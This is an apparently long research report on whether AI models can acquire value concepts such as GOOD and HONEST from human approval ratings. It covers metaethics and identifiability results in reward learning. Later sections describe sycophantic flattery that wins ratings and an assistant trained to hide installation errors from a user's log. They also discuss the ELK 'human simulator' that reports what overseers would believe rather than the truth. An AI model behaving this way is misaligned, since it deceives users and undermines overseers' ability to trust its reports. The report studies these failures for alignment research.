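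Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, sets out the moral version, which goes roughly as follows:

1. People on Earth apply "good" to acts that maximise overall happiness, and this property regulates their use of the word.
2. People on Moral Twin Earth use "good" for the same practical purposes. They deliberate with it, usually try to do what they call good, and resent people who don't. But they apply it to acts that they could will as a universal law, so a different property regulates their use.
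3. If a moral term refers to whatever regulates its use, the two communities' words refer to different properties.
4. An Earthling who calls it good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling who denies this, would then be talking past each other, as in the case of water.
5. But it seems clear that they disagree about the same thing.
6. So what a moral term refers to doesn't depend in this way on what regulates its use.

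The two planets could be replaced by two panels of raters, one approving answers that would make people happiest and the other approving answers that respect certain rules. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) discusses a similar case, supposing that "right" refers to whatever property regulates practices of praise and blame. If reference works that way, models trained on the two panels could acquire different concepts, and their verdicts wouldn't conflict. Horgan and Timmons think a moral term's meaning depends on its role in guiding action. On their view, a lawful link between a panel's approval and some natural property wouldn't show that either model had the concept GOOD.

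Väyrynen replies that the argument leaves out Boyd's requirement that a community's use of "good" tend to get closer to the truth. Suppose both communities go on reasoning without bias. If their views converge, the same property was probably regulating both words, and Boyd can agree that the two communities were disagreeing about it. If their views never converge, at most one community is getting closer to the truth, and something must explain the other's failure. Perhaps "good" plays a different role there, or the community began with too many false beliefs, or its methods are unreliable about goodness. Väyrynen argues that in each case it is no longer clear that the two words refer to the same property, and the objection depends on this being clear.

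His reply relies on what people would come to think if they kept reasoning, but a panel's ratings record only what its members thought at the time. A realist who accepts the reply therefore has a reason to check not only whether a model matches its panel, but also whether it would revise its verdicts given new facts or better arguments.

Realists have other answers. The philosopher David Merli suggests that the two communities may disagree about what to do even if their words refer to different properties, though *On Two Responses to Moral Twin Earth* argues that this doesn't rescue realism. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend their thought experiment against the charge that people's intuitions about it are unreliable. Sayre-McCord accepts that the communities mean the same thing but thinks a realist can explain this. On his view, two people share a moral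 concept if the same moral kind regulates their use of it, and we need moral theory, not natural science, to determine which things belong to the same kind. The happiness panel and the rules panel might then both be responding to instances of goodness, but nobody could find out without first doing some moral philosophy.

### If value consists in approval under the right conditions

On response-dependence views, approval is linked to value more closely than by a causal law, because what people would approve of under the right conditions determines what is valuable. In roughly the same way, a coat is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. Everyone who sees it under a street lamp can be wrong about its colour.

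Roderick Firth proposed a demanding version of this view in 1952. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth held that to call something right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and perceives everything. A summary from the Swiss university EPFL also describes the observer as disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth thought any plausible description of such an observer would be a partial description of God.

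Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston discussed views of this kind in a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Lewis defined values as what we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then asked what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Each question bears on how closely ratings track value. Lewis took valuing something to be wanting to want it, and a rater can enjoy a flattering answer while wishing that he didn't. Raters who have only a minute for each answer are not working under ideal conditions. They may also be a few hundred contract workers, whereas "we" might include everybody.

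On this view, ratings can anchor a value concept only where they match the approval people would give under ideal conditions. They probably do in some cases. If one answer mocks a widow and another comforts her, a rater who prefers the second is unlikely to learn anything that would change her mind. In the treaty case, though, a single fact would reverse the rater's verdict. The two ratings look alike in the dataset, so the learner would need some other way to tell which to trust.

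A learner that also had the concepts INFORMED and IMPARTIAL could combine them with APPROVE to think of what informed and impartial people would approve of. If the view is right, this comes close to thinking of value. GOOD would have constituents after all, and raters could help to teach one of them. Pretraining on human writing might teach the others. But developers cannot define good rating conditions as those in which raters give the right verdicts, because, as Ben-Moshe points out, that definition would be circular.

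Ben-Moshe defends a more modest theory based on Adam Smith's impartial spectator. Smith observed that people constantly judge one another and learn to see themselves as others see them. They then discover that their actual judges are often misinformed or have a stake in the matter. Because they want to deserve praise, not just receive it, they imagine a well-informed and impartial spectator and judge themselves as he would. Smith's learner therefore starts by relying on other people's approval and stops relying on it only because he wants to be worthy of approval. It isn't obvious that a model trained to obtain approval would have anything like that desire.

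Better conditions for judging within one society may not be enough either. A spectator who fairly applied a slaveholding society's standards might count only slaveholders among "all concerned". Ben-Moshe therefore adds a universal spectator who can judge a society's standards as well as apply them. Careful ratings from a slaveholding society could tie a model's value concept only to that society's own standards, not to the universal spectator's.

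Moral Twin Earth can also be a problem for linking value to approval, if the two communities would approve of different things even under ideal conditions. The philosopher Sean Holland has extended the argument to response-dependence, but *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* argues that his extension works only against accounts that make value depend directly on responses.

### If moral judgments express attitudes

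Smith opens his contribution to the symposium with three claims that all seem plausible: moral judgments express beliefs, they have some necessary connection with motivation, and motivation requires desire. The three are hard to reconcile, because a belief doesn't usually bring a desire with it. Expressivists give up the first claim. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012), the first philosophers to do this concluded from Moore's argument that moral words do not describe the world. In their view, someone who says "lying is wrong" is expressing an attitude to lying, or doing something similar.

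If so, approval can't indicate goodness the way red litmus indicates acid, because there is no property of the required kind to indicate. Ratings could still anchor a concept of the raters' attitudes, and could help a model represent the ordinary features the raters favour, such as saying what one believes. Some later expressivists accept talk of moral truths and even moral properties, but only in a thin sense that adds nothing to the moral claims themselves. A property in this sense doesn't explain why anybody approves of anything, so it would not provide the link Fodor's theory requires.

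Expressivists can, however, ask whether a model has acquired the attitude itself. Approval training changes what a model is disposed to do, so it might give the model something like an attitude even if it can't connect the model with a moral property. But it is hard to say when a disposition amounts to an attitude. A thermostat is disposed to keep a room at twenty degrees, but it doesn't favour twenty degrees. If a model's tendency to give honest answers also affected its plans, its criticism of other speakers and its response to pressure, an expressivist would have better reason to say that the model favoured honesty.

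### "Good" in inverted commas

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people endorse a prescription when they make a moral judgment. He separated the meaning of "good" from the criteria people use to apply it, according to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*. Two judges at a flower show may look for different things in a rose, yet both commend the roses they call good.

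Hare also noticed that people sometimes use the word "good" without commending anything. Suppose a shop assistant who finds all formal clothes absurd tells a customer that a navy suit is a good choice for an interview. He means that it is the sort of suit interviewers call good. Hare called this an "inverted commas" use, because the speaker could put the word in quotation marks. People can use the word this way only because others use it to commend things.

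A model trained on approval might learn only what raters call good and how to produce it reliably, without endorsing any of it, just as a shop assistant could sell more suits than anyone else in the shop without liking any of them.

But deferring to other people doesn't always produce a concept in inverted commas. When Putnam deferred to botanists, he was thinking about elms, not about whatever botanists call elms, and if they had mislabelled a tree, he would have been wrong along with them. The shop assistant can't share the interviewers' mistakes like this, because if they like navy suits, navy suits are "good" in his sense. A model would therefore have more than an inverted-commas concept if it treated the raters' verdicts as attempts to get something right, which could fail. Realists could accept that this is enough for GOOD, provided the verdicts had the right link to goodness. Hare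 would still require endorsement, because an anthropologist can think that a tribe's elders have misapplied their own criteria without sharing those criteria.

A model may well write that something everyone approves of could still be bad. This is weak evidence that it distinguishes value from approval, because human authors often make the same point in pretraining text. The evidence would be stronger if the model gave up an answer because it had found something bad about it, even though it had good reason to expect raters to like the answer.

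### Moral advisers and weather forecasters

The philosopher Sarah McGrath raises a problem about relying on anyone's moral verdicts. People can test a weather forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the actual weather. If it rains on about seventy of the hundred days when the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, the forecasts are well calibrated. There seems to be no comparable check on a moral adviser. People can compare the adviser's verdicts with their own, but their own need checking just as much. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath presents the distrust of moral experts as a puzzle for realists, who think there are moral facts for an expert to know. She favours one response but doesn't claim to have a definitive solution.

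Developers can check a rater's beliefs about treaties against an archive, but it is much harder to say what they could check her judgments of kindness against. If they compare her only with other raters, they will learn how much the raters agree but miss any bias they all share.

One reply comes from Boyd, who argues that observation plays the same part in moral reasoning as it does in science. If goodness is a matter of human needs, people can often see whether someone's needs went unmet, partly through introspection and sympathy. For example, parents who followed an adviser's plan for a difficult child could check whether the child ended up friendless, though they would have to assume that being friendless is bad for a child. Boyd accepts that moral observation depends on assumptions, but he points out that scientific observation does too. Someone who uses a mercury thermometer assumes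 that mercury expands with heat. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can check moral verdicts at all, but people disagree far more about the assumptions behind moral checks than about whether mercury expands with heat.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation for the distrust of moral advisers. On any subject, people are suspicious of deferring to someone no better placed to judge than they are, and they may see most others as their equals in moral judgment. If this explanation is right, the distrust doesn't show that moral facts are impossible to check. Developers would still need a reason to treat a particular group of raters as better placed than anyone else.

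### Where ratings come apart from value

Even if approval has a lawful link to value, the link can fail in particular conditions, just as a drought can stop an oak from forming a ring. Human ratings can fail in at least five ways:

- The rater lacks the facts. She approves of a recipe for home-canned beans without knowing that its cooking temperature is too low to destroy the spores that cause botulism.
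- Raters disagree. One thinks it kind to tell a friend that her novel is dull, because it may save her years of work, while another thinks it cruel.
- Presentation sways them. They prefer advice about debt when it comes in neat numbered steps, although a plain paragraph contains the same advice.
- The case lies beyond their experience. Raters in their twenties compare two letters to a man who has just moved his wife of fifty years into a nursing home.
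- The learner can influence the signal. A user submits a business plan with a fatal flaw, the assistant calls it brilliant, and the user gives a thumbs-up.

Developers can reduce several of these problems by giving raters the missing facts, putting both answers in the same format and recruiting people who have cared for a dying husband or wife. Disagreement among raters is harder to remove. Boyd thinks that if people agreed on all the non-moral facts, almost all disagreement about ordinary moral questions would disappear. If he is too optimistic, training on a mixture of verdicts may teach the model a compromise that none of the raters would accept.

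A different kind of problem is that the learner can influence the signal. A user's approval depends partly on how the assistant makes him feel, so an assistant that gets better at winning approval may also find more ways to win it without giving good advice. Its learning can then weaken the link between approval and good advice that it needs to learn from. The appeal of flattery also doesn't obviously depend on the appeal of good advice. People would still enjoy hearing that they were brilliant even if honest criticism no longer pleased anyone. This differs from the case in which raters trust confidence because confident people tend to be knowledgeable. A concept that followed approval here could have two independent links, one to good advice and one to flattery, much as the concept JADE covers two minerals.

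### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a further difficulty, which he calls the pointers problem. People's values concern things in their own picture of the world, including many they never observe, but their approval depends on their estimates of those things.

Suppose Rosa lives abroad and relies on weekly reports to tell whether the staff of a care home treat her grandmother kindly, as she wants them to. On a scale from 0 to 10, the staff's kindness is 5, and she estimates it correctly. The home could train its staff, which would raise the kindness to 8 but her estimate only to 7, because the reports capture only part of the change. Or it could hire a photographer to take cheerful pictures, which would leave the kindness at 5 but raise her estimate to 9. Rosa would rate the home higher if it hired the photographer, but she values the kindness itself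 and would say so if she found out about the pictures.

Rosa cares about the actual kindness, k, but her rating depends on E(k | what she has seen), her estimate of k given her evidence. To predict her ratings well in many different situations, a learner might have to represent both. So the problem doesn't rule out acquiring KIND from ratings like hers, but it does show that a learner with the concept could still earn more approval by acting on her estimate than by acting on the actual kindness.

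It may also be unclear what in the world corresponds to the thing a person cares about. A patient in 1600 might have wanted her four humours in balance, but nobody has humours as she understood them, so a learner with modern medical concepts would find nothing that exactly matched her wish. One suggestion is that the learner should work out which concepts people have, adjust them in ways those people would endorse on reflection, and use the adjusted versions. The patient would probably accept health in place of balanced humours. Boyd could add that she was referring to something real all along, just as he thinks Newtonians referred to mass despite their serious mistakes about space and time. But her ratings would record only her approval of the treatments she was offered, such as bleeding, and not what she would endorse after learning that humours don't exist.

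### Specific and general value concepts

HONEST and CRUEL seem easier to learn from approval than GOOD and RIGHT. Honesty requires that people say what they believe, and cruelty typically involves enjoying another's suffering or not caring about it. Other people can often find out whether someone did so. If a salesman wrote in his private notes that the roof leaks but told the buyer it was sound, we can establish that he lied without a moral theory. Raters of honesty are therefore easier to check than McGrath's moral advisers.

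Moral Twin Earth is also less convincing for specific concepts. Imagine a community that condemns whatever it calls "cruel" but applies the word to every broken promise, even harmless ones, and never to torture. A visitor would probably conclude that the word didn't mean "cruel", rather than that the community had strange opinions about cruelty. The meaning of a word like this seems to depend heavily on what regulates its use, as accounts like Boyd's predict.

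In *Good and Evil*, Peter Geach argues that "good" behaves like "big" rather than "red". A red book is a book and is red, but a big flea is big only for a flea. Similarly, a man can be a good burglar without being good in any other way. A model that learned from ratings what makes a good answer to a cooking question might therefore know very little about what makes a good father or a good law. "Honest" seems to change less from one noun to another, since honesty in both answers and accountants involves not deceiving people.

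The advantage of specific concepts has limits. A doctor who sets a climber's broken leg on a mountainside without anaesthetic causes terrible pain but isn't cruel, while a teacher who reads a pupil's love letter aloud to the class may be cruel without touching anyone. Some philosophers think that nobody could apply CRUEL to new cases like these without understanding what is bad about cruelty. If so, a learner would need a more general evaluative concept before it could fully have the specific one. Others think that the description can be separated from the condemnation, so a model might recognise cruel acts accurately but have only an inverted-commas concept of what is wrong with them.

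Ordinary preference ratings are also a poor way to teach specific concepts. Suppose an amateur singer asks whether she is ready to audition for an opera company, and a rater is asked whether a truthful answer or a comforting lie is better. The rater may pick the lie while knowing which answer is honest, and that choice still trains the model against honesty in this case. If developers asked which answer was more honest, they would get a label about honesty itself.

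## What preference data can determine in principle

Even if developers had unlimited ratings and knew exactly what share of raters would prefer each answer in every pair, they still couldn't work out some things. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits unlimited data. A reward function is a rule that gives every outcome a score, and if two reward functions lead to exactly the same choices, the raters' reward function isn't identifiable from those choices alone. Researchers have proved several theorems about when this happens, each of which depends on assumptions about the raters, such as what sort of mistakes they make and how much they see of what the model did.

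### Reward functions that fit the same choices

The most favourable results are those that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved for raters who compare two sequences of events. Each event has a reward, and G is the total for a sequence, with later rewards counting for less. A rater prefers sequence 2 to sequence 1 with probability

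exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to totals. The parameter β measures how consistently raters choose the better sequence. With unlimited comparisons and a known β, a learner can calculate the difference in G between any two sequences from the share of raters who prefer each.

The rewards of single events are harder to recover. If raters compare only whole sequences, two reward functions fit the same choices whenever

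R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here the model takes action a in situation s and ends up in situation s′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Φ is any function of the situation that has the same value at every starting point and is zero at the end. Whatever Φ adds at one step is subtracted at the next, so it never changes which sequence has the higher total reward. The rewards of events that can't be reached from any starting point can also have any value.

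Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question and then gives a good or a bad answer. If later rewards aren't discounted, one reward function might give 0 for the question, 3 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, while another gives 2 for the question, 1 for a good answer and -2 for a bad one. Both give the good conversation a total of 3 and the bad one 0, so comparisons of finished conversations can't distinguish them. Yet someone with the first reward function values the question only for the answer it leads to, which philosophers call instrumental value, while someone with the second values it for itself, which they call final value. Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity disappears if raters also compare fragments, such as a conversation that stops after the question. Comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every event that can occur.

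Preference data can leave the reward ambiguous even when an assistant answers a single question and there are no steps to divide the reward between. As Liu and colleagues explain, only differences in reward affect the raters' choices, and raters usually compare answers to the same question. A learner could therefore add 10 to the reward for every answer to one question, add nothing for another question, and still fit the ratings. These ratings could teach a model that comforting a widow is better than mocking her, and that giving the right date is better than giving the wrong one. They couldn't teach it whether mocking the widow is worse than getting the date wrong, which most people who have the concept BAD could say at once.

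The raters' inconsistency helps the learner estimate how much better one sequence is than another. If 73% of raters prefer one sequence, the formula (with β = 1) gives a difference in G of about 1, and if 95% do, the difference is about 3. If raters never made mistakes, they would all choose the better sequence in both cases, and the learner would find out only which was better. The percentages measure the difference in G only if raters hesitate because the two totals are close, and not because they are bored or an answer is hard to read. What a learner can identify therefore depends on its model of the rater, as *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also points out. Citing earlier work, it notes that rewards are easier to identify if raters judge how far each sequence falls short of the best available choice than if they judge its total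 reward.

Skalse and colleagues stress that ambiguity does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result. Someone who only wants the best behaviour in the setting where the raters made their comparisons can use any of them. But a value concept should also apply in new settings, where the ambiguity can matter a great deal. Suppose a learner watches a nurse choose a treatment with two equally likely outcomes. Her choice depends only on their average value, so the learner can't tell whether the outcomes are worth 10 and 0 or 5 and 5. In a hospital where the first outcome happens 90% of the time, the treatment would be worth 9 if the values are 10 and 0, but 5 if both are 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if enough of the probabilities change, a reward function learned from behaviour in this way can take any values in the new setting.

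Comparisons of whole sequences avoid this problem, because raters see which outcome happened, but they provide no information about events that never come up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly says that the methods developers use for language models identify differences in reward only across the pairs that the data cover. It adds that optimising a model for preferences doesn't amount to an analysis of people's welfare unless there is a separate reason to interpret the learned reward that way.

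### Separating what raters value from their mistakes

The rater who chose the confident wrong answer about the treaty may value truth and have mistaken confidence for knowledge, or she may value confidence and have chosen what she wanted. The formula that Skalse and colleagues use rules out the first explanation, because it allows only random mistakes that become rarer as the difference in reward grows. Psychologists have found many mistakes that don't fit this pattern.

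In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer without assuming it knows how people go wrong. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p, the planner, turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and biases. If π is what she would do in every situation, a pair fits her behaviour when p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

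To prove this, let p be the planner that produces the rater's policy π whatever reward function it receives. Her choices are then equally consistent with valuing truth, falsehood or the letter Q, given a suitable account of how she pursues what she values. If an assistant tried to serve her values without further assumptions, then whatever it did, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

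That planner looks contrived, and scientists usually rule out contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they find that three absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible. In the first, the rater wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In the second, she always wants to do what she is doing, and she is perfectly rational. In the third, she always wants to do anything except what she is doing, and she is perfectly irrational. These explanations are short because any explanation of her behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and they contain hardly anything more.

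Favouring simpler explanations also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R together fit a rater's behaviour, so do −p and −R, where −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The second pair is almost as simple as the first, since it adds only a couple of minus signs. For example, a rater who loves truth and usually finds it makes the same choices as one who hates truth and usually fails to avoid it.

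A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour seems to need much more information, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one study, people who had just seen an irrelevant number were willing to pay more or less for goods depending on the number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. They support this with the variety of people's judgments about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple theory of those judgments. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.

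People nonetheless attribute values and mistakes to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", which go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation. For example, people might assume that a choice someone regrets after learning the facts was probably a mistake. If the treaty rater found out the real date and said "Oh, I'd have picked the other one", most people would conclude that she valued truth. But her remark is just more behaviour, and under some planner it also fits a love of confidence. It supports the conclusion that she valued truth only if the learner already treats informed second thoughts as better evidence than first reactions.

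To have the concept HONEST rather than a concept of what raters choose, a learner must be able to count some of the raters' choices as errors, which requires assumptions of this kind. The theorem rules out getting those assumptions from the choices alone, but a model could still get them from another source, such as pretraining on text in which people explain, excuse and correct one another's choices.

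Recent papers find similar limits under narrower assumptions, and some ways around them. According to *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), someone who only observes a user's actions can't tell a fixed bias from a preference, and must also intervene to do so. The paper leaves open whether observation alone could identify a bias that changes with the user's beliefs. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers several experts whose reliability the learner doesn't know. Their choices depend only on each expert's trustworthiness multiplied by the difference in reward. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, so honest experts judging by one standard make the same choices as perverse experts judging by the opposite standard. To tell the two cases apart, a learner would need some outside reason to trust at least one expert.

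An outside assumption about what people want can also make it possible to infer their beliefs from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player who is serving and presumably wants to win the game. If an economist fixes the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, they can infer what the player believes about the chances. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to choose well. If the observer assumes only that this person's average regret shrinks over time, the observer can identify the person's favorite action in each situation but nothing general about how the others compare. If the person's mistakes follow the same formula as those of Skalse and colleagues' raters, the observer can bound the error in the whole reward function. The paper concedes that real people don't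 fit this assumption, because they would have to know the exact value of every action.

### When raters disagree

Developers normally pool the choices of many raters and train one reward model on them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that reward model learns. They write u(a, z) for the utility of answer a in hidden context z, which is anything that affects the rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the rater is. The Borda count of an answer is the average probability that it beats another answer:

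BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ p(a, b),

where the sum runs over all the answers b in the set A. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. If developers compare every pair of answers equally often and the reward model can represent any scores, then a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers exactly by their Borda counts.

A score fitted to raters' choices can differ from what people care about, as an example invented for this report shows. Answer A includes a joke at the expense of people with a stammer, and answer B leaves it out. Sixty percent of raters mildly prefer A, with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B. The other 40% strongly prefer B, with a utility of 10 for B and 0 for A. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its fitted score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. But the mean utility is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6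 for A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B.

Here the fitted score depends on how many people prefer each option, not on how strongly they prefer it. Cruelty often pleases many people slightly and hurts a few badly, so a learner that relied on pooled choices would have trouble with exactly the cases where CRUEL matters. If the raters were inconsistent in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, their choices would reveal some of the missing information about strength of preference. The mild 60% would pick A only 73% of the time, while the others would almost never pick it. A would then win about 44% of comparisons, and B would score higher, but only by about 0.25, far less than the difference of 3.4 in mean utility.

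Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which an assistant for college applicants learns to leave out information about a grant for poor students because most of its users are well off. They also prove that no method that learns only from comparisons, however many it has, can always recover the order of the answers by mean utility. The fitted score does put the answers in the right order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer and that variation is reasonably well behaved. This covers raters who are simply imprecise, but not the joke, because including it affects some raters in a way that omitting it doesn't affect the rest.

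Mean utility isn't obviously the right standard either. It assumes that one person's 10 can be compared with another's 1, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. So the result shows that pooling choices settles a moral question, how to weigh people against one another, by a voting rule that perhaps nobody chose. It doesn't show that pooled choices give the wrong answer about value. Raters who understood the rule could also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do.

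Sometimes no set of scores fits the raters' pooled choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two thirds of raters prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. This can happen even if every rater is consistent. One third might rank the answers 1-2-3, another third 2-3-1, and the rest 3-1-2. To match each result, the preferred answer's score would have to exceed the other's by ln 2, about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, even though no rater considers them equal.

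Developers can recover some of what pooling hides. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to produce a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without marking which standard each rater had used. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop made it possible to detect that the labels followed more than one standard. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its range, one version of the new model did so for 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

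*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) supplements comparisons with a different kind of data. It assumes that each answer's utility varies in a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, since doubling both for every answer would leave all the choice probabilities unchanged. But developers can calculate them if they also know how often an answer's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If it exceeds 0 in 84% of cases and 1 in 50%, then r and s must both be 1, because half of a bell curve lies above its mean and about 84% lies above a point one standard deviation lower. The method would need a different curve for the joke, where raters form two separate groups, and it needs raters to interpret each threshold the same way. Still, asking whether an answer is acceptable, as well as which answer is better, gives a learner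 information it can't get from comparisons alone.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Even a rater who makes no mistakes of reasoning can approve of the wrong thing if she can't see everything the model did. Rosa was in this position when she judged her grandmother's care home by its weekly reports. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the general case. A rater sees observations o, forms beliefs B(s | o) about the sequence of events s that produced them, and scores what she sees by its expected value under those beliefs:

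(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

She then compares two observations using the usual formula. If the training method assumes that she saw everything, it learns this expected value instead of G, and the policy that maximizes that value is the one that looks best to her.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If an installation fails and the log stays empty, the user may think the assistant never tried it, which she prefers to a visible error. Unless she is suspicious enough of empty logs, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

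Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy leads the rater to overestimate it more than she would overestimate the best policy. In overjustification, it does worse because it spends effort correcting her underestimates. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard he worked last week and leaves no time to plan the next one. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. They argue that it also applies to direct preference optimisation.

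They then suppose that the learner knows exactly what the rater sees and what she believes on seeing it. A different total-reward function G̃ fits her choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

The constant c does not affect what is best. The set ker B contains every change to the totals that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever she observes. The set im Γ contains the totals that some assignment of rewards to situations could produce. In the software case, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages. If she thinks both equally likely and scores what she sees at 5, each could be worth 5, or the installation could be worth 10 with the messages switched off and 0 with them left on. A learner could therefore conclude that she strongly prefers an assistant that hides things from her.

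A serious difficulty in learning HONEST from approval is that a rater who reads only the answer can't see what the speaker believed, which is what separates a lie from an honest mistake. If nothing she ever observes distinguishes the two, her choices fit both a reward function that penalizes lying and one that penalizes only the lies she would notice.

In other cases zero is the only such change, and her choices then determine G up to a constant, even though she sees only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues give an example in which ordinary training goes wrong although the data contain enough information to get it right. In four small simulations, a learner that took account of what the rater could see found the best action three times, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary training never found it. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small error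 in the learner's model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred G. So a learner that models its raters doesn't necessarily end up with only a concept of what they approve of, because knowing what a rater could see is sometimes the only way to work out what she cares about.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

A learner with an accurate model of its raters could also use it to tell them what they want to hear. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after any series of actions, and its designers choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video, the system must in some sense have worked out that this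 would happen. The designers therefore want to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters can do well on those. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator, which puts the system's information about the diamond into human terms. They call the other the human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. When the thief uses the picture to fool the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. Both fit the labels equally well if people label every training case correctly, but the human simulator fits better if people sometimes make mistakes, because it makes the same ones.

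How much the mistakes matter depends on their kind, as a second invented example shows (again, the arithmetic is the author's own). Raters label 1,000 answers true or false and get 50 wrong. A learner that prefers simple explanations looks for the shortest description of the labels. If it uses a rule that tracks truth, it must also record where the 50 exceptions are. The most compact record takes about 1,000 × H(0.05) bits, where

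H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

is the binary entropy. H(0.05) is about 0.286, so the exceptions cost about 286 bits. A rule that models the raters well enough to predict their mistakes doesn't need the list. It gives the shorter description overall if it costs fewer than 286 bits more than the truth-tracking rule.

That holds only if the errors are systematic. Suppose the raters call every confident answer about medieval history true, and this accounts for all 50 errors. A short addition to the rule then predicts them all. If the 50 errors are instead slips of the finger, nobody could predict them, even with a perfect understanding of the raters' beliefs and tastes. A rule that modelled the raters would need the same 286-bit list as well as its own extra bits, so the truth-tracking rule and its list would be shorter in total. In a mixed case, with 40 systematic errors and 10 slips, the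 slips would still take about 81 bits to list, so modelling the raters would save at most about 206 bits.

*BA-DPO* (2026) proves that when raters are biased to different degrees, a trained policy can absorb their average bias as if it were part of the reward, because that average depends only on the question and the answer. No policy can represent an individual rater's departure from the average, because that depends on who is rating, and the policy is not given this information. In the example above, modelling a shared bias would be more worthwhile with 100,000 answers and the same error rate, because the list of exceptions would grow to about 28,600 bits while the description of the raters' errors would stay about the same length.

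Some systematic errors also seem simple to represent. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models for biases towards longer answers, expressions of certainty or uncertainty, and answers in a particular position. In some of the models, a classifier that used a single direction in the network's internal activity could detect these biases almost perfectly. Other biases were more entangled with the rest of the network. A learner that reproduces the raters' mistakes may therefore be relying on such surface cues without having a concept of approval.

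Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour the direct translator even when the labels don't, and they found a possible failure for each one. Penalising reporters that use a lot of computation could backfire, because if the system's picture of the world is much more detailed than a person's, simulating the person may take less computation than translating directly. They were more hopeful about checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many cases. For example, a reporter that reveals tampering only where people could have noticed it would produce a suspicious pattern, though it might learn to pass those checks too. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict, since a human simulator ignores most of what the system has worked out. A human simulator could get round this by using that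 extra information to choose randomly among the stories that fit the video.

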